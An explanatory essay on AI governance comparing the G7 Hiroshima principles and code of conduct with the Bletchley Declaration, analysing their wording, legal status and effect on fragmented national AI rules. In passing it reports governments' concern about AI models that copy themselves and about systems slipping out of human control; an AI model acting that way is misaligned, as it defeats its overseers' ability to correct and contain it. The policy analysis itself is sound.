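# International declarations on AI: the G7 Hiroshima principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the fragmentation of national rules

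## What these declarations are and what regulatory fragmentation means

On 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part) welcomed eleven Guiding Principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a Code of Conduct that expands the principles into actions. On 1 November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which deals mainly with the risks of the most capable AI models. These texts are non-binding declarations, which lawyers also call soft law. Governments agreed to them publicly, but they create no legal duty and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

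Meanwhile, countries, and sometimes states and cities, were writing binding rules on AI that do not match. This mismatch is called regulatory fragmentation. The question connecting the two subjects is whether a text with no legal force can change what companies and governments do and bring the binding rules closer together.

### Treaties, statutes, pledges and declarations

Hollis (2020) distinguishes treaties from political commitments in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, guidelines for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States on law. The guidelines define an agreement as mutual consent to a commitment about future behaviour. An agreement is a treaty if it is in writing and international law governs it. It is a political commitment if no law gives it force and only politics or morality holds the participants to it. A government that breaks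 a political commitment disappoints its partners, but unlike a treaty violation, this does not break the law.

Statutes bind the people and companies in one jurisdiction. A legislature passes them, and courts or officials can enforce them. A voluntary pledge is a company's own promise, and no government has to be party to it. At the Bletchley summit, only governments put their names to the Declaration, but a separate statement the next day, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), named ten AI companies alongside the governments. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct falls between a government text and a company pledge, because governments wrote it and companies may endorse it.

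It can be hard to tell a treaty from a political commitment, and the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, has been working on the problem since 2023. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, which Santalova (2026) sets out in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. Under these, whether a text is binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to establish that it isn't. Without such a clause, lawyers look at the evidence as a whole. The title alone proves little. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that the United States regards some memorandums of understanding it has signed as binding, although that title usually marks an informal arrangement.

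The two 2023 texts differ slightly in how they indicate their legal status. In the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7 describes the contents as "voluntary guidance". The Bletchley text, in the version the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no such disclaimer, so readers have to infer its status from the wording, which clearly points to a political commitment. "Declaration" is on Hollis's list of titles that suggest such a commitment. The text ends with a list of "countries represented", where a treaty would have parties, and it has no clauses on entry into force, withdrawal or disputes.

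A non-binding agreement can still have legal effects. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explains that the Commission's drafters deliberately wrote that such agreements create no rights or obligations "as such", since they may still help a court interpret a treaty or have effects under a country's own law. Santalova adds that they can be a step towards a treaty, and reports that the Commission's members were more cautious about estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on a position others have relied on. According to Hollis, a political commitment usually acquires legal effect only after a state takes a further decision, such as writing its terms into a statute. The governments' later actions therefore matter more than the signing of the 2023 declarations.

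### How to read the verbs

Diplomats choose verbs to show how much they are promising. Negotiators who do not want to create a treaty avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and even "will" can cause confusion. The State Department's guidance recommends "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead.

"Affirm" expresses a shared opinion. When the Bletchley countries affirm that AI should be safe, they don't oblige anyone to act. "Recognise", "welcome" and "note" are no stronger. "Encourage" and "call on" express a wish that others would act. The Bletchley governments encourage "all relevant actors" to be transparent about how they will measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but those actors are mostly companies that did not sign the declaration. "Resolve" states what the signatories themselves intend to do. For instance, they resolve to support an international network of research on frontier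 AI safety, and an observer can later check whether they did.

"Commit" is the strongest of the four, and the Bletchley Declaration does not use it. The G7 uses it for both governments and companies. In "We also commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools, the governments make a promise about their own actions. In other passages of the Code of Conduct, "organizations" commit to research or to reducing risks. The G7 drafted that promise for companies to make, and it applies only to those that choose to endorse the code.

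An occasional "must" does not change the status of either text. In the Bletchley Declaration the word appears once, in a remark that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", which doesn't name anyone responsible for considering it. The Code of Conduct says states "must abide by" their obligations under human rights law, but those obligations already existed. The Bletchley text also qualifies its commitments. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, including in the passage where governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, so a government that never acts can say that action was not appropriate.

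### What existed before 2023

Both texts built on earlier international work. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The Recommendation contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation. A month later the G20, a wider group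 that includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from the same text.

The OECD can also pass Decisions, which bind its members. It chose a Recommendation, which is not binding but carries an "expectation that Adherents will do their best" to put it into practice.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI. All 193 of its member states adopted it, including China and the United Kingdom, as Computer Weekly reported in *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. It is also non-binding, and it covers a wider range of topics, including surveillance, social scoring and the environment.

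Both came before capable chatbots were available to the public, and the OECD soon had to revise its text. In November 2023 it changed its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate "content". A fuller revision in May 2024 added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also put more emphasis on cooperation between jurisdictions, because many of them had begun making their own AI policies.

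### From ChatGPT to two parallel efforts

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, by the Japanese officials Teramura and Iida (2025), begins its account of the G7 effort with these two releases. Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, had been raising AI governance in the group since 2016, but the subject had now become urgent for its officials.

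The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023 and stressed that countries' AI governance frameworks need to be interoperable. At the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May, the leaders told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The suggested topics were copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The ministers issued a first statement on 7 September. On 30 October the leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct.

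The United Kingdom convened its summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It also invited governments from outside the G7, including those of China, India, Brazil and Kenya. The governments at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first of the summit's two days. The British and G7 efforts did not compete. All seven G7 countries signed up to both, and in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued two days before the summit, the leaders said they looked forward to it.

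On 1 December, G7 ministers agreed on the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which combined the principles and the code with an OECD report on generative AI and a set of joint projects. They also added a twelfth principle and addressed the whole list to everyone who builds or uses AI, whereas the October version had addressed only developers. The year's work ended with a leaders' statement on 6 December, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

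### Four ways in which rules can differ

Regulatory fragmentation means that jurisdictions' rules for the same AI system differ in whom they cover, what they require, by when, or who enforces them. It happens within countries as well as between them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes two American laws that a maker of hiring software might encounter.

New York City's 2021 law and Colorado's law, as first adopted, differ in whom they cover. The New York City law applies mainly to employers that use automated tools in employment decisions. Colorado's law placed duties on the developers of AI systems as well as the businesses that deploy them.

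The duties differed too. A New York employer may not use such a tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Colorado asked for "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination, without prescribing a method. A clean audit might be good evidence of reasonable care, but it would not automatically satisfy Colorado's law.

Rules differ in their timing. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*. Singapore launched a framework for AI agents the same day, but it is voluntary and so has no compliance deadline. Colorado assigned enforcement to the state attorney general, and New York City to its department of consumer and worker protection. Two offices with different staff and priorities can interpret even similar wording differently.

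### Three degrees of coordination

The loosest kind of coordination is a shared vocabulary. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system. Companies therefore know that the different rules concern the same kind of system, but the rules can still require different things. For example, Regulation Tomorrow's *IRSG report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises an industry group's finding that most frameworks draw on the same OECD and G7 principles but differ widely in how they treat them.

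Interoperability goes further, letting a company satisfy several different sets of rules with the same tests, documents or procedures. Suppose a developer tests a model once for its ability to help with cyberattacks and sends the results to regulators in two countries. The rules are interoperable if both regulators can use the results, even if each makes its own judgement. Under mutual recognition, the second regulator would accept the first one's certificate and ask for nothing more. This requires much more trust, because the second country depends on the first regulator's competence.

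Harmonisation means making the rules themselves the same. Faveri and colleagues treat it as much the same idea as interoperability, and define regulatory interoperability broadly, as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. The narrower definition, which separates the two, is more useful for judging the 2023 declarations, because neither aims at identical rules. The Bletchley governments recognised that "our approaches may differ", and the G7 wrote that jurisdictions may implement the code in their own ways while governments work on something "more enduring".

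### Who bears the costs

Developers feel fragmentation first. They have to find out which rules apply to them, prove compliance several times over, and choose among competing auditors. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) adds uncertainty about liability, and pressure to keep data within particular countries. Large firms can hire lawyers for this. A new entrant often cannot, so the burden may end up protecting the incumbents. (Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the report by Faveri and colleagues, and a large developer has an obvious interest in cheaper compliance, though the point about new entrants does not depend on that.)

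Fragmentation also causes problems for regulators. Firms can choose the jurisdiction with the lightest rules. A government making new rules can copy existing ones, which keeps things simple but entrenches their flaws, or write its own, which might be better but adds to the fragmentation. Users may see products arrive late or cost more, and their protection depends on where they live. Smaller countries are probably in the weakest position. A developer can decide that a small market with its own rules is not worth entering, and a small government has few people to write rules or check compliance. Tech Policy Press's *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* warns of "global digital divides" for similar reasons.

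Some observers are less troubled by fragmentation because separate rules let governments try different approaches and fit them to local needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that fragmentation "is not a failure", since AI governance will increasingly develop where people use the technology, in banks, laboratories, hospitals and city governments. This argument seems more persuasive for a diagnostic tool used in one country's hospitals than for a general-purpose model sold in much the same form everywhere.

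## What the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct ask for

The Hiroshima texts share one list of eleven requests to organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 published several versions of the list, which differ in detail and slightly in their intended readers. The governments themselves promised very little, mainly to work on tools for monitoring what developers do.

### How the documents fit together

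The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is the basic version, with eleven numbered principles and a short explanation of each. The Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct repeats the eleven headings almost word for word and adds detail under most of them. For instance, under both texts organizations should test their systems by methods such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but only the code lists risks to test for. Although the G7 released both on the same day, the principles still include the G7's promise to write the code.

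The code is for organisations "developing the most advanced AI systems". The principles are for organisations that develop or use such systems, and despite the title, the G7 added that they "should apply to all AI actors" where applicable. In December the ministers issued a separate text for this wider audience, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. It repeats the eleven headings without the explanations, and the ministers acknowledged that only developers can apply some of them. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot cannot secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The hospital can apply the twelfth principle, which the ministers added for everyone. It asks AI actors to promote responsible use, mainly by improving their own and other people's digital literacy, including awareness of how AI can make disinformation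 worse. It also encourages them to share information about new risks.

In December 2023, the G7 (2023) combined these texts with an OECD report and a set of joint projects in the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which adds no further rules for developers. One of the projects is an international challenge to find and test ideas for countering disinformation. The ministers also clarified that people who use open-source advanced AI "are not exempt" from the relevant principles.

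None of the documents defines "most advanced". They set no threshold of computing power or capability and list no models, so each developer has to decide whether the code applies to it.

### Testing before release

The first action in the code is also the longest. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, especially before release. They should test in secure environments and at several points in development, using both internal testing and independent outsiders. They should also document their datasets, processes and decisions, which would help someone trace the origin of a problem later. When they design these tests, developers who endorse the code commit to pay attention to seven kinds of risk:

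- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the possibility that a system makes them easier for non-state groups to develop
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- health and safety, including a system's capacity to control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
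- harm to individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, for example through disinformation
- chain reactions, in which a single event "could affect up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community

The G7 did not rank these risks, although they range from discrimination, which was already common in 2023, to self-replication, which was largely hypothetical. It also did not ask developers to avoid every dangerous capability. In the code, it acknowledged that dangerous cyber capabilities can also help defenders and may be worth including in a system.

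This action is weakest on what developers should do after a bad result. Developers commit to "devote attention" to the seven risks "as appropriate", and to work with others on measures to reduce them. If a developer finds that its new model gives useful help with a biological weapon, it should apply "appropriate mitigation" under the code, so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks". The code sets no level of risk at which the developer should delay the release, and no test for whether its safeguards are good enough. It also does not specify how much access outside testers should get, who chooses them, or whether they may publish what they find.

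The introduction comes closest to a prohibition. It says organisations should not build or release advanced AI that weakens democracy, does particular harm to people or communities, helps terrorists, encourages crime, or poses "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 calls such systems "not acceptable" but doesn't define "substantial", and in practice the developer decides which risks qualify.

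### Monitoring, public reports and incidents

Once a system is on the market, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to let users and outside researchers report problems, for example through bounties (payments for finding flaws), and to keep records of reported incidents.

The third action, on public reporting, is one of the more concrete ones. It asks developers to publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases" and keep it up to date. The report should include details of the safety, security and human rights evaluations, the system's capabilities and significant limitations, an assessment of its effects on society, and the results of red-teaming. It should also be clear enough for customers and users to understand. Outsiders can check much of this, including whether a report exists, but the developer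 again decides which releases are "significant".

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) compares several policies against a list of transparency indicators, which are specific facts a developer might disclose. The G7 code covers 12 of them, compared with 9 for Canada's voluntary code, 7 for the pledges that American AI companies made to the White House in 2023, and 30 for the European Union's AI Act, a binding law that was then close to adoption. The G7 code was therefore more demanding on transparency than the other voluntary texts, but much less so than the EU's law. The count treats all indicators as equally important, and it measures what the texts request, which may be more than companies disclose. Still, the gap is clear from the code's own list for transparency reports, which omits training data, the computing power used, and the people who labelled the data.

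The fourth action asks developers to share information with one another, governments, researchers and the public. This covers evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also join or set up bodies that work on shared standards and good practice. The code does not define an incident, name an authority to receive reports or set a deadline, as an incident-reporting law normally would. It says developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", and that the reporting should protect intellectual property.

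### Risk policies, security and provenance

Under the fifth action, developers should write, publish and apply risk management policies that set out how the organisation identifies and reduces risks and who is accountable. They should update these policies regularly and train staff in them. The policies should also cover privacy, including the privacy of users' prompts and the system's outputs. Beyond this, the G7 asks only that the policies take "a risk-based approach", which generally means stricter measures for greater risks.

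The security action has the most operational detail. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so under the code, developers should keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access. They should also assess cybersecurity risks, have a process for managing vulnerabilities, and review their security regularly. To detect insider threats, such as an employee copying the weights, they should run a programme with protection that matches what they give their most valuable trade secrets. This is a useful benchmark because companies already protect their trade secrets for their own benefit. The code warns against "unsanctioned release" of weights, so it does not appear to rule out developers publishing them deliberately.

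The seventh action covers provenance, or where a piece of content came from. Developers should use watermarks or similar methods "where technically feasible" so that people can identify AI-generated content. The attached data should identify the service or model that made the content. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether a text or image came from their system, and the G7 encourages labels so that users know when they are dealing with an AI.

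### Research, beneficial uses, standards and data

The remaining four actions are broader, and it would be harder to show that a developer had not followed them. Developers should prioritise research on reducing risks, including work on protecting children, avoiding bias and limiting environmental damage. They should also prioritise AI that addresses "the world's greatest challenges", notably climate, health and education, and support digital literacy. A company could meet the request to address these challenges with almost any project in medicine, and it is unclear how anyone would measure whether the company had prioritised them.

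The G7 encourages developers to work with standards bodies on common methods for testing, watermarking, cybersecurity and public reporting. Although the wording is vague, this action could reduce regulatory fragmentation, because regulators in different countries could accept the same test if they all relied on the same standard.

In the last action, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias, and to adopt safeguards for privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. Suggested methods include transparency, privacy-preserving training techniques, and tests to ensure that a system does not reveal confidential data. The G7 also says that organisations should comply with applicable law, which they are already required to do.

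### Where the wording is firm and where it is hedged

The whole code comes with the condition that developers follow it "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". The eleven actions include "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" fourteen times in total, plus variants such as "where feasible" and "where possible and appropriate".

Some of these hedges are reasonable. A university laboratory and a company with a billion users need different procedures, and no one can watermark a type of content for which no working method exists yet. Other hedges remove most of what the code asks for. A developer asked to share information about dangerous capabilities only "as appropriate" can tell nobody and still claim to have followed the code.

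The verbs also vary in strength. The strongest, "commit", mostly applies to things that are hard to check. Developers commit to pay attention to the seven risks, collaborate on reducing them, conduct research and invest in tools, but the code sets no amounts or dates for any of this. The exception is the commitment to have a process for managing vulnerabilities and to review security regularly. The checkable requests, such as publishing transparency reports and restricting access to weights, mostly use "should". On bounties, AI labels and nearly everything to do with data, developers are only "encouraged" to act.

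A developer that wanted to do the minimum could therefore follow the code with fairly little effort. It would still have to publish something about each major model and have policies that outsiders can read. Critics and journalists could then hold the company to those documents, and in some jurisdictions a false public statement could have legal consequences under ordinary consumer or securities law.

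### What changed from the draft

The G7 had circulated its *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* earlier in October 2023. The final text kept most of the draft, but several changes gave developers more leeway.

| Subject | Draft | Final principles |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI" | "the most advanced AI systems" |
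| Unacceptable AI | Includes systems that "violate human rights" | Phrase removed; "substantial risks" to human rights remain |
| Watermarking | No condition in the heading | "where technically feasible" |
| User information in provenance data | Left out | "need not include user information" |
| Managing risks | "throughout the AI lifecycle" | "where feasible throughout the AI lifecycle" |
| Training data | "data input controls and audits" | "data input measures and protections" |

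The change on training data seems the most important. In the draft, organisations "should commit" to safeguards on personal data, copyrighted material and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities". The last category could have included detailed laboratory instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. The final version of this principle does not call for audits or mention harmful capabilities, and it uses "encouraged" instead of "should commit". The final principles still support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the code lists transparency as only one of several measures that a developer "could include".

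The final text on provenance data lets developers include information about the user in a watermark, although the draft would have kept such information out. This change is worse for anyone who wants to publish anonymously.

Some of the edits strengthened the text. In the final principles, the G7 added evaluation reports to the information developers should share, and datasets to what they should secure. It also tied public reporting to accountability as well as transparency.

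The two texts of 30 October differ slightly on criminal misuse. Under the principles, organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "enable criminal misuse", while the code uses "promote" instead of "enable". The code is narrower on this point because a developer with poor safeguards might enable fraud without intending to, whereas promoting it suggests intent.

### What the governments undertook

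The governments' main promise was to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools that would "help organizations stay accountable". This commits the G7 only to proposals, and the tools are meant to help companies account for themselves, without government inspection. In March 2024, according to CAIDP, G7 ministers asked the OECD to develop the tools, and in February 2025 the OECD opened the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire that organisations answer publicly.

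The leaders also promised to review and update both texts "as necessary" to keep up with the technology. The Reporting Framework has since been revised, and G7 ministers commended the revision in May 2026, but their declaration does not mention any revision of the code.

In their December 2023 work plan, the G7 ministers said they would seek support from other governments, urge more developers to commit to the code, and set up a website listing those that had. They welcomed the organisations that had "already given statements" of support. Such statements are less formal than the pledges some companies have made to their own governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) observed that companies had still not signed on to the G7 code in the way they had signed certain national commitments. This makes it hard to say exactly who has endorsed the code,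 and when a company fails to follow one of the eleven actions, it may be unclear whether it ever promised to.

The G7 presented these actions as temporary, asking organisations to follow them "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It did not specify in the text when this period ends or what happens to the code once a country has its own law. The code could lapse in that country, or it could remain useful as a common reference for comparing different laws. In the policy framework, the ministers wrote only that the principles "can inform" their policymaking.

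CAIDP supports the Hiroshima process, but in June 2025 it urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights".

One other sentence, which appears in both the principles and the code, matters for national rules. In the Hiroshima AI Process code, jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions in different ways". One country could write the eleven actions into a statute, another could require them only of companies that sell to the government, and a third could leave everything to the companies. All three would be consistent with the text. The sentence probably made agreement easier among governments with very different attitudes to regulation. It also means a government can't use the code to object when another member's rules differ from its own.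 The ministers still stressed interoperability between frameworks in December 2023, but left open how governments would achieve it.

### The Friends Group

The G7 countries and the EU cannot set worldwide expectations alone, so Japan set up a wider group of supporters, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Fumio Kishida, then the prime minister, launched it on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, 2024). By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the European Union, according to the list kept by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

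The list includes all the G7 countries and all 27 EU member states, so the G7 texts or EU law already covered many of its members. The other members are more varied and include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa have not joined. Brazil attended the group's March 2026 meeting as an observer.

Joining is easy, and the ministry describes the group as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the process, whose members meet online and in person to exchange information. Kishida went further at the launch, saying that members would work to implement the principles and the code. But the ministry's description does not require members to pass a law, adopt the code for their own agencies or report on progress. Membership shows that a government is sympathetic to the G7's approach,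 and perhaps that it values good relations with Japan, but it is weak evidence that the country's rules will resemble the code.

Participation is also uneven. In March 2026, 34 of the group's 66 members at the time took part in its Tokyo meeting, and nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

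Companies and international organisations can join a parallel Partners Community, which supports the group's work and encourages developers to use the Reporting Framework. It had 55 members in November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and several AI safety non-profits. Meta and xAI were not listed. Joining is separate from endorsing the code, since partners too declare support only for the "spirit" of the process.

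The March meeting produced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's Action Plan (2026), a list of projects that members and partners intend to carry out "on a voluntary basis". About half concern AI governance: workshops on the OECD principles and the Reporting Framework, seminars on transparency, and a study of interoperability. The rest concern the use of AI, including courses from the World Bank and Japan to help members build skills and infrastructure.

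Companies and international organisations lead many of the projects. Ministries or regulators from only four member countries (Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt) appear among the project leaders. Several of the companies' entries describe things they were already doing. Autodesk, a maker of design software, mentions more than 40 "transparency cards" it has published on AI features in its products, and Salesforce its free online courses. These may well be useful, but the plan gives no reason to think the companies would not have done them anyway.

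The interoperability study is more relevant to fragmentation. Volunteers compare the Hiroshima texts with their own governance frameworks to find where they match. Singapore and Japan plan to compare the code with the AI governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). This could show companies in the region where the same work would meet requests in both documents. The only other project leader is Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which is comparing the Reporting Framework with the rules that schools and accreditation bodies use. No project in the plan involves a government changing its own rules.

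## What the Bletchley Declaration commits governments to, and how it differs

The Hiroshima texts are mostly requests to developers. In the Bletchley Declaration, which is little more than a thousand words long, governments mainly describe which risks worry them and how they intend to work together. They promise to cooperate, support research and keep talking, but each remains free to choose its own rules.

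### From everyday AI to the frontier

The declaration's first three paragraphs concern AI in general. The governments observe that AI is already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and they call for action on many concerns, including fairness, privacy and human oversight. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a paper from a workshop that Google organised with two American universities, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier texts such as the OECD Recommendation had already covered every one of these concerns except manipulated or deceptive content.

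In the UK government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration, the fourth paragraph defines "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with some narrow AI that could cause harm. A protein-design program, for example, might count if it could help someone design a toxin. The definition has no threshold for computing power or test scores.

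The definition also leaves unclear which day "today" refers to. If it means 1 November 2023, the definition now covers many models, including some that can run on a home computer. If it moves with the technology, models that counted as frontier AI in 2023 have since dropped out, although they are no less dangerous than before. In its chair's summary of the summit, the UK government described the frontier as "constantly moving", which suggests that the standard was meant to move too.

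The governments say these models could be dangerous because people may misuse them, or because of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly means that a system acts in ways its makers did not want and may struggle to correct. They worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with disinformation, which AI could amplify. They add that the models' capabilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. In the declaration's best-known line, they warn of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

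In this sentence, the governments agreed that catastrophe is possible, but they did not estimate how likely it is, define "catastrophic" or mention human extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, written for a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, saw an international consensus that future developments could be catastrophic if safety is not a priority. This seems a fair reading, though the Declaration's sentence also covers models that only match the best of 2023.

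The governments wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and should meet it through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". Christodorescu and colleagues paraphrase this as "primary responsibility", which slightly overstates it, since the governments also wrote that nations, civil society and academia have a role. Ó hÉigeartaigh places responsibility mostly on wealthy technology companies and "the governments of countries that house them". On that view, the United States and China would have more responsibility than Chile or Kenya. This is a reasonable position, but the governments did not assign any country a larger share of the work in the declaration.

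### Facts, encouragement and promises

Most sentences in the declaration state a fact or an opinion. The governments affirm, recognise or note that AI brings benefits and risks, that many of the risks cross borders, and that developing countries could benefit from help with AI skills and infrastructure.

Only one sentence of the Declaration encourages companies to do anything. In it, the governments ask only for "context-appropriate" transparency about companies' plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. A company could meet that request by publishing its plan for testing a model without publishing the results.

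The promises are in the sentences where governments "resolve" to act. There are four such sentences in the UK government's text. The governments resolve to:

- work together on the broad range of AI risks, using existing international bodies
- intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and bring in more countries
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- sustain a global dialogue on AI and continue research on frontier AI safety

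The governments also "look forward to meeting again in 2024", and the text gives no other date for anything they plan to do. None of this requires a government to pass a law, spend a particular sum or create a new office.

The research network is the most concrete promise, but the governments did not say who would run or fund it, or which laboratories would belong. The network also "encompasses" existing collaborations, so a government could count research it was already funding as its contribution. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported that some participants wanted a framework for sharing safety research, but that the summit ended without firm plans for one.

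The declaration also sets an agenda for frontier risks. The governments will identify risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them, based on evidence, which they will update as models improve. On policy, they will build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". These include greater transparency from private developers, ways to measure and test models, and more expertise inside government.

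The word "respective" means that each country makes its own policy. If British researchers found that a new model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and shared the evidence with the other signatories, one government could order the developer to fix the model, another could publish a warning, and a third could decide that the benefits outweigh the risk. All would be acting consistently with the declaration.

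### Clauses that accept national differences

Governments protected this freedom in several places. They will collaborate on policy only "as appropriate". They recognise that countries "should consider the importance of" a proportionate and "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which could include classifying risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Britain, as host, may well have supplied some of this language. Sanchez-Graells mentions in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* that the British government also described its own AI policy of March 2023 as "pro-innovation".

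A country with a detailed AI law and a country with none could therefore both agree to the text without changing their domestic laws or policies. This helps explain how the European Union, which was then finishing its AI Act, could sign alongside governments that had no plans for a similar law.

One clause leans towards common rules, but in it the governments only "note the relevance" of working together, where appropriate, on shared principles and codes of conduct. The G7 had released a set of principles and a code of conduct two days earlier, so the drafters almost certainly had them in mind. The declaration does not name the Hiroshima process, perhaps because China and most of the other countries at the summit had no part in writing its texts.

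### Who agreed, and why it mattered

The declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union, but not Russia. The countries include every G7 country, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Ukraine and three African countries: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024. It had not signed in 2023 because it was not represented at the summit, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). The declaration has no procedure for new members, and the UK government recorded the addition in a note below the list of countries. New Zealand had by then signed a ministerial statement from the next summit, in Seoul. In the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the science minister, Judith Collins, announced no new rules to go with the decision. The next step was a public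 consultation on a strategy "to encourage greater use of AI".

The countries that endorsed the declaration attracted more attention than its promises, mainly because they included both the United States and China. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), whose authors include a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, described the declaration as the summit's most notable outcome. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called it a landmark because "the world's greatest AI powers" had agreed on the urgency of understanding the risks. The governments agreed much less on how to respond to those risks.

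It matters which countries signed because developers in the United States and China make most of the leading models, so precautions in only one of these countries would leave much of the risk in place. Each government also has less reason to accept burdensome precautions if it thinks the other doesn't take the danger seriously. A shared statement that catastrophic harm is possible doesn't solve this problem, but officials on both sides can quote it to each other. Countries that build no frontier models also had a say, and they too would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that AI had made easier.

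The declaration probably attracted so many signatories because it imposes no firm duties and its promises are weak enough for almost any government to accept. China's support was also fragile. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, China did not sign the declaration at the Seoul summit six months later, though it signed again at the summit in Paris.

### Other announcements at the summit

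Some of the better-known results of the Bletchley summit are not in the declaration. The chair's summary, the UK government's own account of the two days, helps distinguish these results from what the declaration contains.

On 2 November, the day after they agreed the declaration, the governments agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report fits the declaration's promise of a shared scientific understanding, but the declaration does not mention it. The UK also presented its new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models and studying their risks. The declaration did not require any country to set up such an institute.

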